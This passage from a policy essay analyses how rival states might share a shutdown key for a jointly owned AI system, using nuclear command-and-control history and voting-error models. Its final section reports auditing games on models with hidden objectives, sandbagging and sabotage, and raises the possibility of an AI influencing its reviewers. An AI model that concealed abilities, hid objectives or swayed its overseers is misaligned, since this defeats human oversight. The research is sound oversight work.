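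*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes using off-chip equipment to monitor the connection between a data centre and the outside world, which would avoid redesigning every processor. This too provides evidence about the system but doesn't stop it.

In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. He judged that off-switches inside chips still needed research and development, although Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. He rated cryptographic control by several parties "speculative", the lowest category, because no prototype existed. His review dealt with approval to start a training run, but the questions it left open, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens if one doesn't respond, also apply to a shared system. He expects many states to reject any scheme that gives one authority the power to disable their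 chips, and he found no detailed design for dividing that power among several countries.

Ansari cites an estimate that the key mechanisms would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to deploy widely. On that schedule, a programme that started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

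## What nuclear locks show about shared control

Governments have divided control over nuclear weapons since the late 1950s so that, as with a split key for a shared AI system, nobody can act alone. Most of these arrangements divided control among officers of one country or between allies. In the early 1990s, however, four states tried to share control of the weapons on their soil while relations between two of them, Russia and Ukraine, were worsening.

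### Always and never

A nuclear weapon is supposed to work whenever the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls the first aim positive control and the second negative control in its book *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*. The aims conflict because most barriers to improper use also slow down proper use. For example, storing a warhead away from its missile makes accidents and unauthorised launches less likely, but it also delays an authorised launch while the crew puts the two together.

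A shutdown switch has the same two aims. It should stop the shared system whenever enough holders ask, and at no other time. A switch that fails the first test causes missed halts, and one that fails the second causes false halts. (Holders with poor judgement can cause both, however good the switch is.)

Two kinds of safeguard mainly serve the "never" side. The first is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to carry out any dangerous act together. It protects against one person who is deranged, bribed or confused, but not against two who conspire or a bad order that both obey.

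A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. It prevents anyone without the code from arming the weapon, including the soldiers who look after it. The Soviet Union had similar locks. Bruce Blair, an American expert whom SIPRI quotes, described missile crews who had to enter codes from their superiors and had three tries before the system locked them out.

### Minuteman: two votes, one order

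Minuteman, an American missile kept in underground silos, has both kinds of safeguard. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a former launch control centre in South Dakota. Two officers received a coded order, checked that it was genuine and took two keys from a locked safe. They had to turn the keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't turn both. Even then, the missiles couldn't launch until a second vote arrived from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

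Launching the current missile, the Minuteman III, takes votes from two separate crews, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*. The crews first need a code to enable the missile, a step one officer compares to cocking a pistol. The two members of each crew must then turn a key and three launch switches simultaneously to send their crew's single vote. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a crew can send its vote to any number of missiles in its squadron, including those another crew looks after.

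One crew can't launch a missile alone. It can try to inhibit a launch, but if the launch is authorised, several other crews can override the attempt.

A Minuteman squadron has five launch centres. If any two votes are enough to launch, the earlier formula for blocking a decision gives 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, so four crews would have to withhold their votes to prevent it. Either officer can block a crew's vote, so four officers from different crews could prevent a launch. A launch also takes four officers, the full crews of two centres. The airborne post upsets this balance because, as Wiese explains, the Air Force can set the missiles to accept radio signals from an aircraft, which could launch them even if someone had compromised every crew underground.

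Only the president can authorise a launch. The crews check that the order is real and carry it out, but they don't vote on whether to go to war. The rule keeps a few rogue officers from starting a nuclear war and a few reluctant ones from defying the president. A shared AI system would have no one in the president's position, so its holders would be voting on whether the system was dangerous, and two of them could honestly disagree about the same evidence.

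### Thor: a British key and an American key

Thor was an American nuclear missile that Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) operated until 1963. The two countries' agreement of February 22, 1958, made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how they put this into practice for the 60 missiles in Britain.

The Labour opposition questioned how much say Britain had over American nuclear operations on its soil. Under this pressure, the British government asked for a clause that would "at least appear" to give Britain some physical control. In the resulting two-key system, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer took orders through his own country's chain of command, so either government could prevent a nuclear launch.

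The two-key system was less reliable than it sounded. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to expose weaknesses rather than exploit them.

The two vetoes were also unequal. RAF crews ran the sites, and only one American took part in each launch. Twigge and Scott think it perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed its missiles in a crisis, but virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British. A treaty on a shared AI system could likewise give two owners identical keys, but if one owner's engineers ran all the data centres, the other owner would have the weaker veto.

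Pressure for speed weakened another safeguard. The original plan was to keep the warheads in storage and fit them only in a crisis. That would have taken 57 hours if they were at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England, or 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. With the warheads already fitted, a missile could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the authorities decided to leave the warheads on the missiles.

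This caused a legal difficulty for the Americans, who were supposed to keep custody of their warheads. An adviser told the secretary of state, Christian Herter, that once a warhead was on a British-operated missile, the only real control the Americans had was one of the keys. Britain held the other key and could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds. The keys started as one safeguard among several and became the main one. The owners of a shared AI system might make similar changes as they came to depend on it, for instance by lengthening its licences so that a broken cable couldn't disrupt a hospital.

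It is unclear how well the joint decision would have worked in a real emergency. Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, said that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 he repeatedly tried to reach the Air Ministry in London and the American Strategic Air Command, and that nobody answered. But his senior staff officer remembered continuous contact with both. Neither government ever ordered a launch. The last Thors left service in August 1963, after Britain's defence minister decided that they were too expensive and of little use for retaliation.

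### The locks of 1962

The Thor missile never had permissive action links. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered them for nuclear weapons in Europe. The order covered all weapons the United States had assigned or would later assign to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them.

Kennedy was so worried about the nuclear weapons in allied hands that he stopped sending more until officials had plans for the locks. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, quotes two fears behind the programme: "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

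Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims for the locks, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop an individual psychotic from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it by force.

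Wiesner thought existing measures had at least partly achieved the first aim. The fourth would need a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers hadn't developed one. The tamper-responsive enclosures that Petrie and Aarne want for AI chips follow the same principle.

The programme was quick and cheap. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a numerical code. Some bombs would at first have only a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner offered Kennedy five options. The smallest, at about $3 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft ready for immediate take-off. Kennedy chose the largest, which cost about $23 million and was due for completion in August 1964, a year after the last Thor left service. The National Security Council's *Assignment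 of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the programme received the highest national priority in March 1963.

How much control a lock added depended on where the Americans kept the code. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold it. If a distant headquarters held the code, nobody near the weapon could use the weapon without permission, but a broken communications link would make it useless. If the American officer guarding the weapon held the code, the weapon would be as ready as before, but under no tighter control. The security of a split key for AI also depends on where the shares are kept. Two governments could divide a key between their capitals and then, for convenience, store both shares in one data centre, where a single intruder could take them.

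The United States alone controlled the codes, so the locks did not divide authority among the allies. An allied air force could refuse to fly an American bomb, so both countries had a veto over the weapons assigned to allied forces. But the locks gave a host country no way to stop American forces from using the weapons they kept on its territory. Italy had wanted control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its soil, according to the National Security Archive. A faithful copy of a permissive action link on a shared AI system would let one owner decide whether the system ran.

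### Ukraine's missing button

The Soviet Union required three officials to authorise a launch. SIPRI reports that from the early 1980s the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a briefcase for sending a code, and that the system combined the three codes into a single permission. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the chief of the general staff may have had access to all three briefcases for a day or two. Dividing a code among three people gives little protection if one of them can take the others' parts.

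The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving its long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The four states signed a first agreement at Alma-Ata on December 21. Under its terms, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994), Russia's president would decide whether to use the weapons, "with the consent of" the other heads of state and under procedures the four states would work out together. This arrangement was to last until Belarus and Ukraine had got rid of all their nuclear weapons.

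The Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge* reported the next day that the leaders still had to agree on who could order the use of the weapons. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, wanted a separate agreement on the missiles in his country.

A second agreement followed in Minsk on December 30. Russia's president would now decide on a launch "in agreement with" the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and after consulting the other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics. On paper, any one of the four leaders could prevent a launch.

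SIPRI expected the veto to be weaker in practice. Russia would probably consult the others only if time and circumstances allowed, and the veto would cover only the weapons outside Russia.

The equipment gave the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine little power over the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory. Budjeryn (2022) explains that Soviet engineers had built the missile forces as one system, with underground cables that led to Moscow. Authority to launch rested with Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the Commonwealth's joint forces. A special communications network linked Yeltsin's office with those of the other three leaders, so they could tell him that they objected. They asked for a key to the weapons but didn't get one, and they had no code to withhold if Yeltsin went ahead.

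Ukraine looked for a technical solution in the spring of 1992, when it was already arguing with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. On April 2, President Leonid Kravchuk met senior officials and weapons experts to discuss nuclear policy. They included Yakov Aizenberg, whose Kharkiv company, Khartron, designed missile guidance systems. He confirmed that engineers could not equip the command system with the "blocking button" Ukraine wanted unless Russia agreed. A week later, Ukraine's parliament called for developing "technical means" to ensure that nobody used the strategic weapons based in Ukraine.

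The main obstacle to a new lock was that it had to work with the command system, which Russia controlled. Lack of expertise was less of an obstacle, because a Ukrainian factory called Monolith had built the Soviet counterparts of permissive action links, though the designs came from St Petersburg.

Ukraine gained control of almost everything around the missiles. Kravchuk placed the strategic forces under Ukraine's "administrative" control in April 1992, and a new centre in the Defence Ministry oversaw everything except command and control. Many of the troops swore loyalty to Ukraine, including, by mid-1993, those guarding the central warhead stores. SIPRI points out that the three states could physically obstruct a launch, for example by parking a truck on top of a silo. To rely on this method, Ukraine would have needed a loyal soldier and a truck at every silo, and enough warning to block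 the silos before a launch.

The United States did not regard the promised veto as control. In May 1992 it signed a protocol making the four states parties to START, a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons. An official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, explains that Russia's duty to seek another state's agreement did not give that state "control" of nuclear weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could therefore join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons. In the Thor case, American officials had worried that Britain's key might count as custody. Russia's duty to seek agreement raised no such worry, probably because it gave the other states so little power.

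Joint command ended on June 15, 1993, less than 18 months after the Minsk agreement. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, argued that the Commonwealth could not have the right to control nuclear weapons because it was not a state. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and security assurances. By 1996 all the Soviet warheads outside Russia had been moved there, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard.

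The case of Ukraine and Russia is the closest that rivals have come to sharing a nuclear lock, though they never did share one. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Ukraine had already promised to give up the weapons and only wanted to be able to block their use, whereas the owners of a shared AI system would all want it to work. Russia also controlled all the codes from the start, which owners who built a system together could avoid. Ukraine's experience suggests that they should settle who holds the keys, and test them, before the system starts running, because once one owner controls the only working switch, the others need its permission to add another.

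### Sharing the design of a lock

In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) recall that during the Cold War, American scientists shared information with the Soviet Union about technologies for preventing unauthorised nuclear use. They argue that the United States and China should follow this example by cooperating on AI safety while they compete.

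The article mentions the exchange in one sentence and does not specify what the scientists shared, when they shared it or whether the Soviet Union used it. Soviet locks did become strict. SIPRI believed they covered all types of long-range weapon, including submarine missiles. American submarine crews, by contrast, already held the codes that unlocked their missiles, though a launch still required a separate authorisation code and several crew members acting together. SIPRI attributes the Soviet emphasis on preventing unauthorised use to a centralised and suspicious leadership, so American advice may have made little difference.

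Knight and Singer propose that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, groups that attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, without revealing which attacks worked. The countries could also compare outside safeguards, such as filters that block harmful content. Anything that required access to a model's inner workings would be off limits, because it could help a rival build better AI.

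That limit makes sense for countries with separate systems. Each would have a reason to help the other prevent accidents, just as the United States gained if no Soviet officer could launch a missile on his own. The limit would not work for a shared system, because all the owners would need to examine its inner workings to judge whether to halt it. A government that learns how to build a better lock can also still keep every code to itself. The exchange is therefore a precedent for making each country's own controls safer, which is a much smaller step than sharing control with a rival.

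China Books Review's *Before parity*, also from 2026, draws the more pessimistic lesson from the Cold War that serious talks about controlling AI will have to wait until China's capabilities match America's. The two governments have since begun a dialogue on AI risks, though neither has proposed letting the other shut down its AI systems.

### Which act should need two keys?

Nuclear locks guard an act that is normally safe to refuse. If a Thor crew had only one key, or if the code for a bomb never arrived, the weapon could not be used. In wartime this could be a serious failure, which is why Minuteman crews can override one another. But a missile can spend its whole service life in a silo without anyone needing to launch it. The United States also had many other weapons, so a British refusal to launch the Thors would not have disarmed it.

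"Joint consent" over a shared AI system could mean consent to run it or consent to halt it. If the United States and China must both turn a key to *run* the system, either can stop it, but if both must turn a key to *halt* it, either can keep it running.

| Act that needs both keys | Harm if it wrongly goes ahead | Harm if someone wrongly blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a missile | An unjustified nuclear attack | None in peacetime; a failed defence in war |
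| Running the shared system | A dangerous system stays on | People lose a sound system |
| Halting the shared system | People lose a sound system | A dangerous system stays on |

The last two rows list the same two harms in opposite columns. Someone who compares the running system to a nuclear weapon will conclude that both countries must consent to running it, which means either can halt it (the any-party rule). Someone who fears the collapse of hospitals and power grids will compare the halt to the weapon and conclude that both countries must consent to a halt (the unanimity rule). Since either side of this argument can cite Thor, nuclear practice doesn't settle which rule to use, and the owners have to compare the two harms and how likely each one is.

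A missile key has to work once, if ever, but a key that lets an AI system run has to work every time the system's licence needs renewing, perhaps every few days for years. Wiesner could accept that a weapon wouldn't work if its code failed to arrive, because the failure would matter only if someone had ordered the weapon's use. If a licence renewal code fails to arrive, a system that millions of people are using can shut down.

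The analogy is more helpful when a refusal leaves things in a tolerable state. For example, if both countries must approve a new version of the shared system and one refuses, people can keep using the old version, provided it is sound. Similarly, if one owner refuses to delete a model that the owners have already paused, the model stays in storage, where someone might steal it but it isn't doing any harm. In both cases, requiring two keys would work much as it did for Thor. The hardest decision is whether to pause a system that people depend on and that may be dangerous, because pausing it and leaving it running could both cause harm.

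## How often each rule gets it wrong

The owners of a shared system have to weigh missed halts against false ones, and a simple model shows how the voting rule affects both. Suppose each holder reviews the system and decides independently whether to ask for a halt. The probability that a holder asks is 0.8 if the system is dangerous and 0.1 if it is sound. These invented figures describe a competent reviewer who sometimes errs in either direction.

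The model also assumes that the holders judge independently. One holder's failure to notice that a system is dangerous does not change the chance that the others will miss it, and one holder's false alarm about a sound system does not change the chance that the others will raise one.

With two holders and the any-party rule, a dangerous system keeps running only if both holders miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so the holders catch 96 percent of dangers. A sound system keeps running only if neither holder raises a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, so 19 percent of reviews of a sound system end in a false halt. Under unanimity, both holders must ask for a halt, so they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of dangers and wrongly halt a sound system in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of reviews.

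For larger groups, let *a* be the chance that a single holder asks. The chance that at least *m* of *n* holders ask is the sum, for every *j* from *m* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *j*) × *a*ʲ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders out of *n*. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one false halt in twelve independent reviews of a sound system.

| Holders | Requests needed | Dangers caught | False halts per review | At least one false halt in 12 reviews |
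|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 96% | 19% | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 64% | 1% | 11% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.2% | 27.1% | 98% |
| 3 | 2 | 89.6% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 3 | 3 | 51.2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1 | 99.97% | 41% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 64% |
| 5 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while adding holders can reduce both. A three-of-five rule catches more dangers than a two-of-three rule and produces fewer false halts. A two-of-five rule is also better on both counts than the any-party rule between two rivals, as is a four-of-five rule than unanimity between two. These gains depend on the new holders being as competent and independent as the first ones.

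Economists have used the same arithmetic to study companies. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argued that an organisation's structure affects how its members' mistakes combine. In a "hierarchy", every level must approve a project before it goes ahead, while in a "polyarchy" any one unit can approve it. If the project is halting the AI system, the unanimity rule is a hierarchy and the any-party rule is a polyarchy.

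### How much worse a missed halt must be

The better rule depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much each error costs. Suppose 1 percent of reviews concern a dangerous system. Let a false halt cost 1 unit and a missed halt cost *C* units, where *C* counts only the extra harm compared with halting in time. The average cost of a review with two holders is then:

- Any-party rule: 0.01 × 0.04 × *C* + 0.99 × 0.19 = 0.0004*C* + 0.1881
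- Unanimity rule: 0.01 × 0.36 × *C* + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0036*C* + 0.0099

The any-party rule causes less expected harm when 0.0032*C* is more than 0.1782, or when *C* is more than about 56. Two rivals should therefore require unanimity if a missed halt is 30 times as bad as a false one, but let either of them halt the system if it is 1,000 times as bad.

This break-even point assumes that 1 percent of reviews concern a dangerous system. It would fall to about 5 if the share were 10 percent and rise to about 562 if it were 0.1 percent. Two governments that agree on how much harm each kind of error does could still disagree about the rule because one thinks dangerous systems are rarer.

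Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a general formula for the best threshold. In the example, each request for a halt multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. Each holder that doesn't ask multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 2/9. The odds start at 1 to 99, so a halt with exactly *m* requests out of *n* is worthwhile if

8ᵐ × (2/9)ⁿ⁻ᵐ × *C* > 99.

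The best threshold is the smallest *m* that satisfies this condition. For two requests out of five, 8² × (2/9)³ is about 0.70, so *C* has to be more than 141.

| Holders | Cost of a missed halt, in false halts | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Under 56 | Unanimity |
| 2 | Over 56 | Any-party |
| 3 | Under 7 | Unanimity |
| 3 | 7 to 251 | Two of three |
| 3 | Over 251 | Any-party |
| 5 | Under 0.1 | Unanimity |
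| 5 | 0.1 to 4 | Four of five |
| 5 | 4 to 141 | Three of five |
| 5 | 141 to 5,075 | Two of five |
| 5 | Over 5,075 | Any-party |

With five holders, the two extreme rules are best only when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Unanimity is best only if a missed halt does less than about a ninth of the harm of a false one, and the any-party rule only if a missed halt does more than 5,000 times the harm.

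Sah and Stiglitz also show that a group should require more votes to approve a project when good projects are rarer. Likewise, shutting down a shared system should require requests from more holders when real dangers are rarer. A larger group also needs a higher threshold, but the threshold should rise by less than one vote for each new member.

The model gives some support to the mixed rule described earlier, in which the threshold rises with the severity of the halt. With the costs in that illustration and $50 trillion of damage at stake, *C* is 499 for a pause, 24 for an extension and 4 for a deletion. Each figure is the damage minus the cost of the halt, divided by the cost of the halt. With three holders and a 1 percent chance of danger, the cheapest rules are any-party for the pause, two of three for the extension and unanimity for the deletion. The costs, like the error rates, are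 invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of figures.

### How false halts accumulate

Under the any-party rule, two holders have a 19 percent chance of a false halt at each review of a system that should keep running. Over a year of monthly reviews, they have about a 92 percent chance of at least one false halt (1 − 0.81¹²) and should expect two or three. Under unanimity, the chance of at least one in a year is 11 percent.

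If 1 percent of reviews concern a dangerous system, most halts would be false, meaning they would stop a sound one. The share would be about 95 percent under the two-holder any-party rule and 61 percent under unanimity. After a few false halts, the owners might stop taking requests seriously or change the rule, even if it was working as they intended.

Repeated reviews also give the holders more chances to catch a danger. Under unanimity, two holders miss a dangerous system 36 percent of the time in one review, but only 4.7 percent of the time (0.36³) in three. Three reviews under this rule would therefore catch 95 percent of dangers, with a 3 percent chance of a false halt. A single any-party review catches nearly the same share of dangers but causes far more false halts. Repeated reviews help only if the danger develops slowly enough to allow them.

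The calculation also assumes that each review is independent of the others. If the holders' monitors missed a flaw in March, they would probably miss it again in April. False alarms may repeat too, because some sound systems look suspicious every month while others never do. The chance of at least one false halt in a year would then be lower than 92 percent, but the owners of a system that always looked suspicious would have to halt it repeatedly.

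### The unilateralist's curse

The growth in false halts under the any-party rule is a case of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example in which any of twenty countries can cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. Even if every country is honest and cares only about the common good, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate.

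In one model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is below zero by the typical size of an error (one standard deviation). A single agent has about a 16 percent chance of acting wrongly. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 percent.

In the running example, the chance of a false halt under the any-party rule is 10 percent with one holder, 19 percent with two, 41 percent with five and more than 50 percent with seven.

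The curse also affects unanimity. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any one agent can block an action that needs everyone's agreement, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. If a halt requires unanimity, the chance of missing a needed one is 20 percent with one holder, 36 percent with two and 67 percent with five. The curse is therefore an argument against both letting any single holder order a halt and requiring all of them to agree, and the argument gets stronger as the number of holders grows.

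Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents could share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree. They could hold a majority vote, which in a five-agent simulation did almost as well as a decision-maker who knew the true value. Or each agent could set itself a stricter standard, even without talking to the others.

The stricter standard resembles careful bidding at an auction. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that every other participant valued the item at less than the winner did, so the winner may have paid too much. A careful bidder therefore offers less than its own estimate. Likewise, a holder that is about to halt the system alone should consider why no other holder has asked for a halt.

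In the example, a holder that sees warning signs and knows nothing about the others' views should put the chance of danger at 7.5 percent. If one other holder has reviewed the system and not asked for a halt, the figure falls to 1.8 percent. If four others have reviewed it and not asked for a halt, the figure falls to 0.02 percent, well below the holder's initial estimate of 1 percent. So when only one of five equally good and independent reviewers raises an alarm, their combined reviews are evidence that the system is sound.

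*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action for every kind of agent, because agents that allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. But governments may find it hard to make that allowance, especially if a holder believes it has better intelligence than its rival or that its rival has a reason to keep quiet. In either case, the holder could be right to discount its rival's silence.

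### Voting strategically under unanimity

So far, each holder has voted according to its own review. In 1998 the voting theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed, in a study of juries, that this may not be the best strategy when a decision must be unanimous. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* explains that requiring more votes to convict can sometimes make wrongful convictions more likely, even though people who are especially worried about convicting the innocent naturally want a higher threshold.

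Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict. If they all do, they have probably seen signs of guilt. A juror with doubts may conclude that the doubts are mistaken and vote to convict too. When several jurors reason this way, they can convict a defendant whom most of them privately thought innocent.

The same can happen when three holders must all agree to a halt. Suppose a missed halt is 100 times as bad as a false one and the chance of danger is again 1 percent. A holder that has seen nothing wrong knows that its vote matters only if the other two ask for a halt. If those two vote honestly, their requests raise the chance of danger to about 13 percent, even after allowing for the holder's own reassuring review. Because a missed halt is so much worse than a false one, any chance of danger above 1 percent justifies a halt, so the holder should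 ask for one.

If every holder always asked, however, the requests would carry no information. The holders are in equilibrium when each one that has seen nothing wrong asks about 35 percent of the time. Each then asks with probability 0.87 if the system is dangerous and 0.41 if it is sound. Cubing these figures gives the results for unanimity:

| Rule with three holders | Dangers caught | False halts |
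|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | 51% | 0.1% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 66% | 7% |
| Two of three | 90% | 2.8% |

When holders vote strategically, unanimity misses more dangers and causes more false halts than two of three. With the two errors weighted as they are here, holders have no reason to vote strategically under the two-of-three rule. With five holders, unanimity with strategic voting catches 65 percent of dangers with 10 percent false halts, while three of five catches 94 percent with 0.9 percent. Adding more holders doesn't solve the problem, because the rates under unanimity approach 65 percent of dangers caught and 15 percent false halts.

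Sah and Stiglitz also found that strategic members would vote honestly, provided each was right more often than not. But they compared only voting with one's own evidence and voting against it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result arises because members can sometimes ignore their evidence.

The jury result may matter less for governments than one would expect from the figures. It applies most directly to a simultaneous vote without discussion, but rivals would probably see one another's requests and could wait for the others to move first. A government that had found nothing wrong would also have trouble justifying a halt request to its public. Discussion might reduce the problem, but Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity doesn't seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought.

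### Shared evidence

Rivals that own a system together might use the same monitors, logs and inspectors. If they had all the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, either all of them would ask for a halt or none would. Every rule would then catch 80 percent of dangers with 10 percent false halts, and adding more holders would not change either rate.

More realistically, suppose the holders reach one shared verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. With two holders, the any-party rule then catches 88 percent of dangers with 14.5 percent false halts, and unanimity catches 72 percent with 5.5 percent. The break-even point is still about 56, because the shared verdicts halve both the extra dangers the any-party rule catches and the extra false halts it causes.

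The choice of rule changes if the holders share only one kind of error. Suppose a dangerous system hides its faults either from every holder or from none, while false alarms remain independent. Both rules then catch 80 percent of dangerous systems, but the any-party rule wrongly halts a safe system 19 percent of the time and unanimity only 1 percent, so unanimity is clearly better.

Now suppose a faulty joint monitor causes all the false alarms, so that every holder raises one at the same time, but the holders look for real dangers independently. Both rules then have a false-halt rate of 10 percent, but the any-party rule catches 96 percent of dangers and unanimity only 64 percent, so the any-party rule is clearly better. Before choosing a rule, the owners would therefore need to know which mistakes their reviewers are likely to make together. They couldn't learn this from a single figure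 for how often the reviewers agree.

Sharing raw evidence can still help, because a yes-or-no vote leaves out most of what a holder knows. Two weak warnings might be alarming together even if neither alone would lead a holder to ask for a halt. The owners could get some of the benefits of both shared evidence and independent judgment by giving every holder the same access but letting each use its own experts and tools.

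### Unequal stakes and dishonest votes

Sah and Stiglitz assume that members share the same goals and differ only in their judgement. Rival owners would also differ in what they stood to lose. Suppose a worried owner asks for a halt 95 percent of the time if the system is dangerous and 30 percent of the time if it is safe, while a reluctant owner asks for one 50 percent of the time if it is dangerous and 2 percent if it is safe.

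With these two holders, the any-party rule catches 97.5 percent of dangers with 31 percent false halts, and unanimity catches 47.5 percent with 0.6 percent false halts. The any-party rule now halts the system more often because the worried holder makes most of the decisions, and unanimity halts it less often because the reluctant holder does. Adding a third holder with the original rates and requiring two of the three to request a halt catches 87.5 percent of dangers with 3.7 percent false halts, close to the result for three identical holders.

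The owners also have no single break-even point, because their stakes are unequal. If a missed halt is 200 times as bad as a false one for the first owner but only 20 times as bad for the second, the first should prefer the any-party rule and the second unanimity.

A dishonest holder votes the same way whatever the evidence, perhaps because someone has captured it or because it wants to hurt a rival. Under the two-of-three rule, if one holder never asks for a halt, the other two must both ask, so the group catches 64 percent of dangers with a false-halt rate of 1 percent. If one holder always asks, a request from either of the others is enough, so the group catches 96 percent of dangers with a false-halt rate of 19 percent. Two honest holders on their own would have the same rates under a rule that requires both requests or a rule that requires only one.

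*When Consensus Acquits* considers courts whose judges may have been captured. The usual theory assumes that each judge votes on separate evidence, so each extra vote to convict is further evidence of guilt. If capture is possible, a unanimous verdict is hard to interpret, because either an honest court or a captured one could have returned it. The best rule may then be to acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, had such a rule.

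Owners would be unwise to ignore a unanimous request for a halt, since a mistake could be very harmful. But if a capable AI might have influenced all the reviewers, their unanimous agreement that it is safe is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How reliably experts detect a misaligned model

Nobody has measured how often governments would recognise a dangerous shared system. The nearest evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model or piece of work and another team tries to find it.

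*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game, three of four teams found the hidden objective that researchers had trained a model to pursue. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. States that jointly own a system would therefore have good reason to insist on equal access to its training data, because an owner without it might be much worse than the others at detecting a hidden objective.

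*AuditBench* tests an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these, a subtle preference for one country's geopolitical interests, is especially relevant to rival owners. With the best set of tools, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 58 percent of runs. On the hardest group of models, it averaged 22 percent across all the tools. The investigator was a small model, so newer ones would probably do better. Because every model had a hidden behaviour and the investigator could make ten guesses, the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

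*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which specialists tried to tell which of five models were concealing their abilities. At first they classified only one correctly, and they wrongly flagged all three models that were not concealing anything. With more powerful methods they classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that the game was too small to estimate detection rates.

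A larger experiment gives figures that fit the model. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to judge whether a researcher had deliberately sabotaged a piece of AI safety research. A human expert stood in for a misaligned AI. At one level of suspicion, the auditors flagged 51 percent of the sabotaged work and 31 percent of the honest work. At a lower level, they flagged 82 and 73 percent, respectively.

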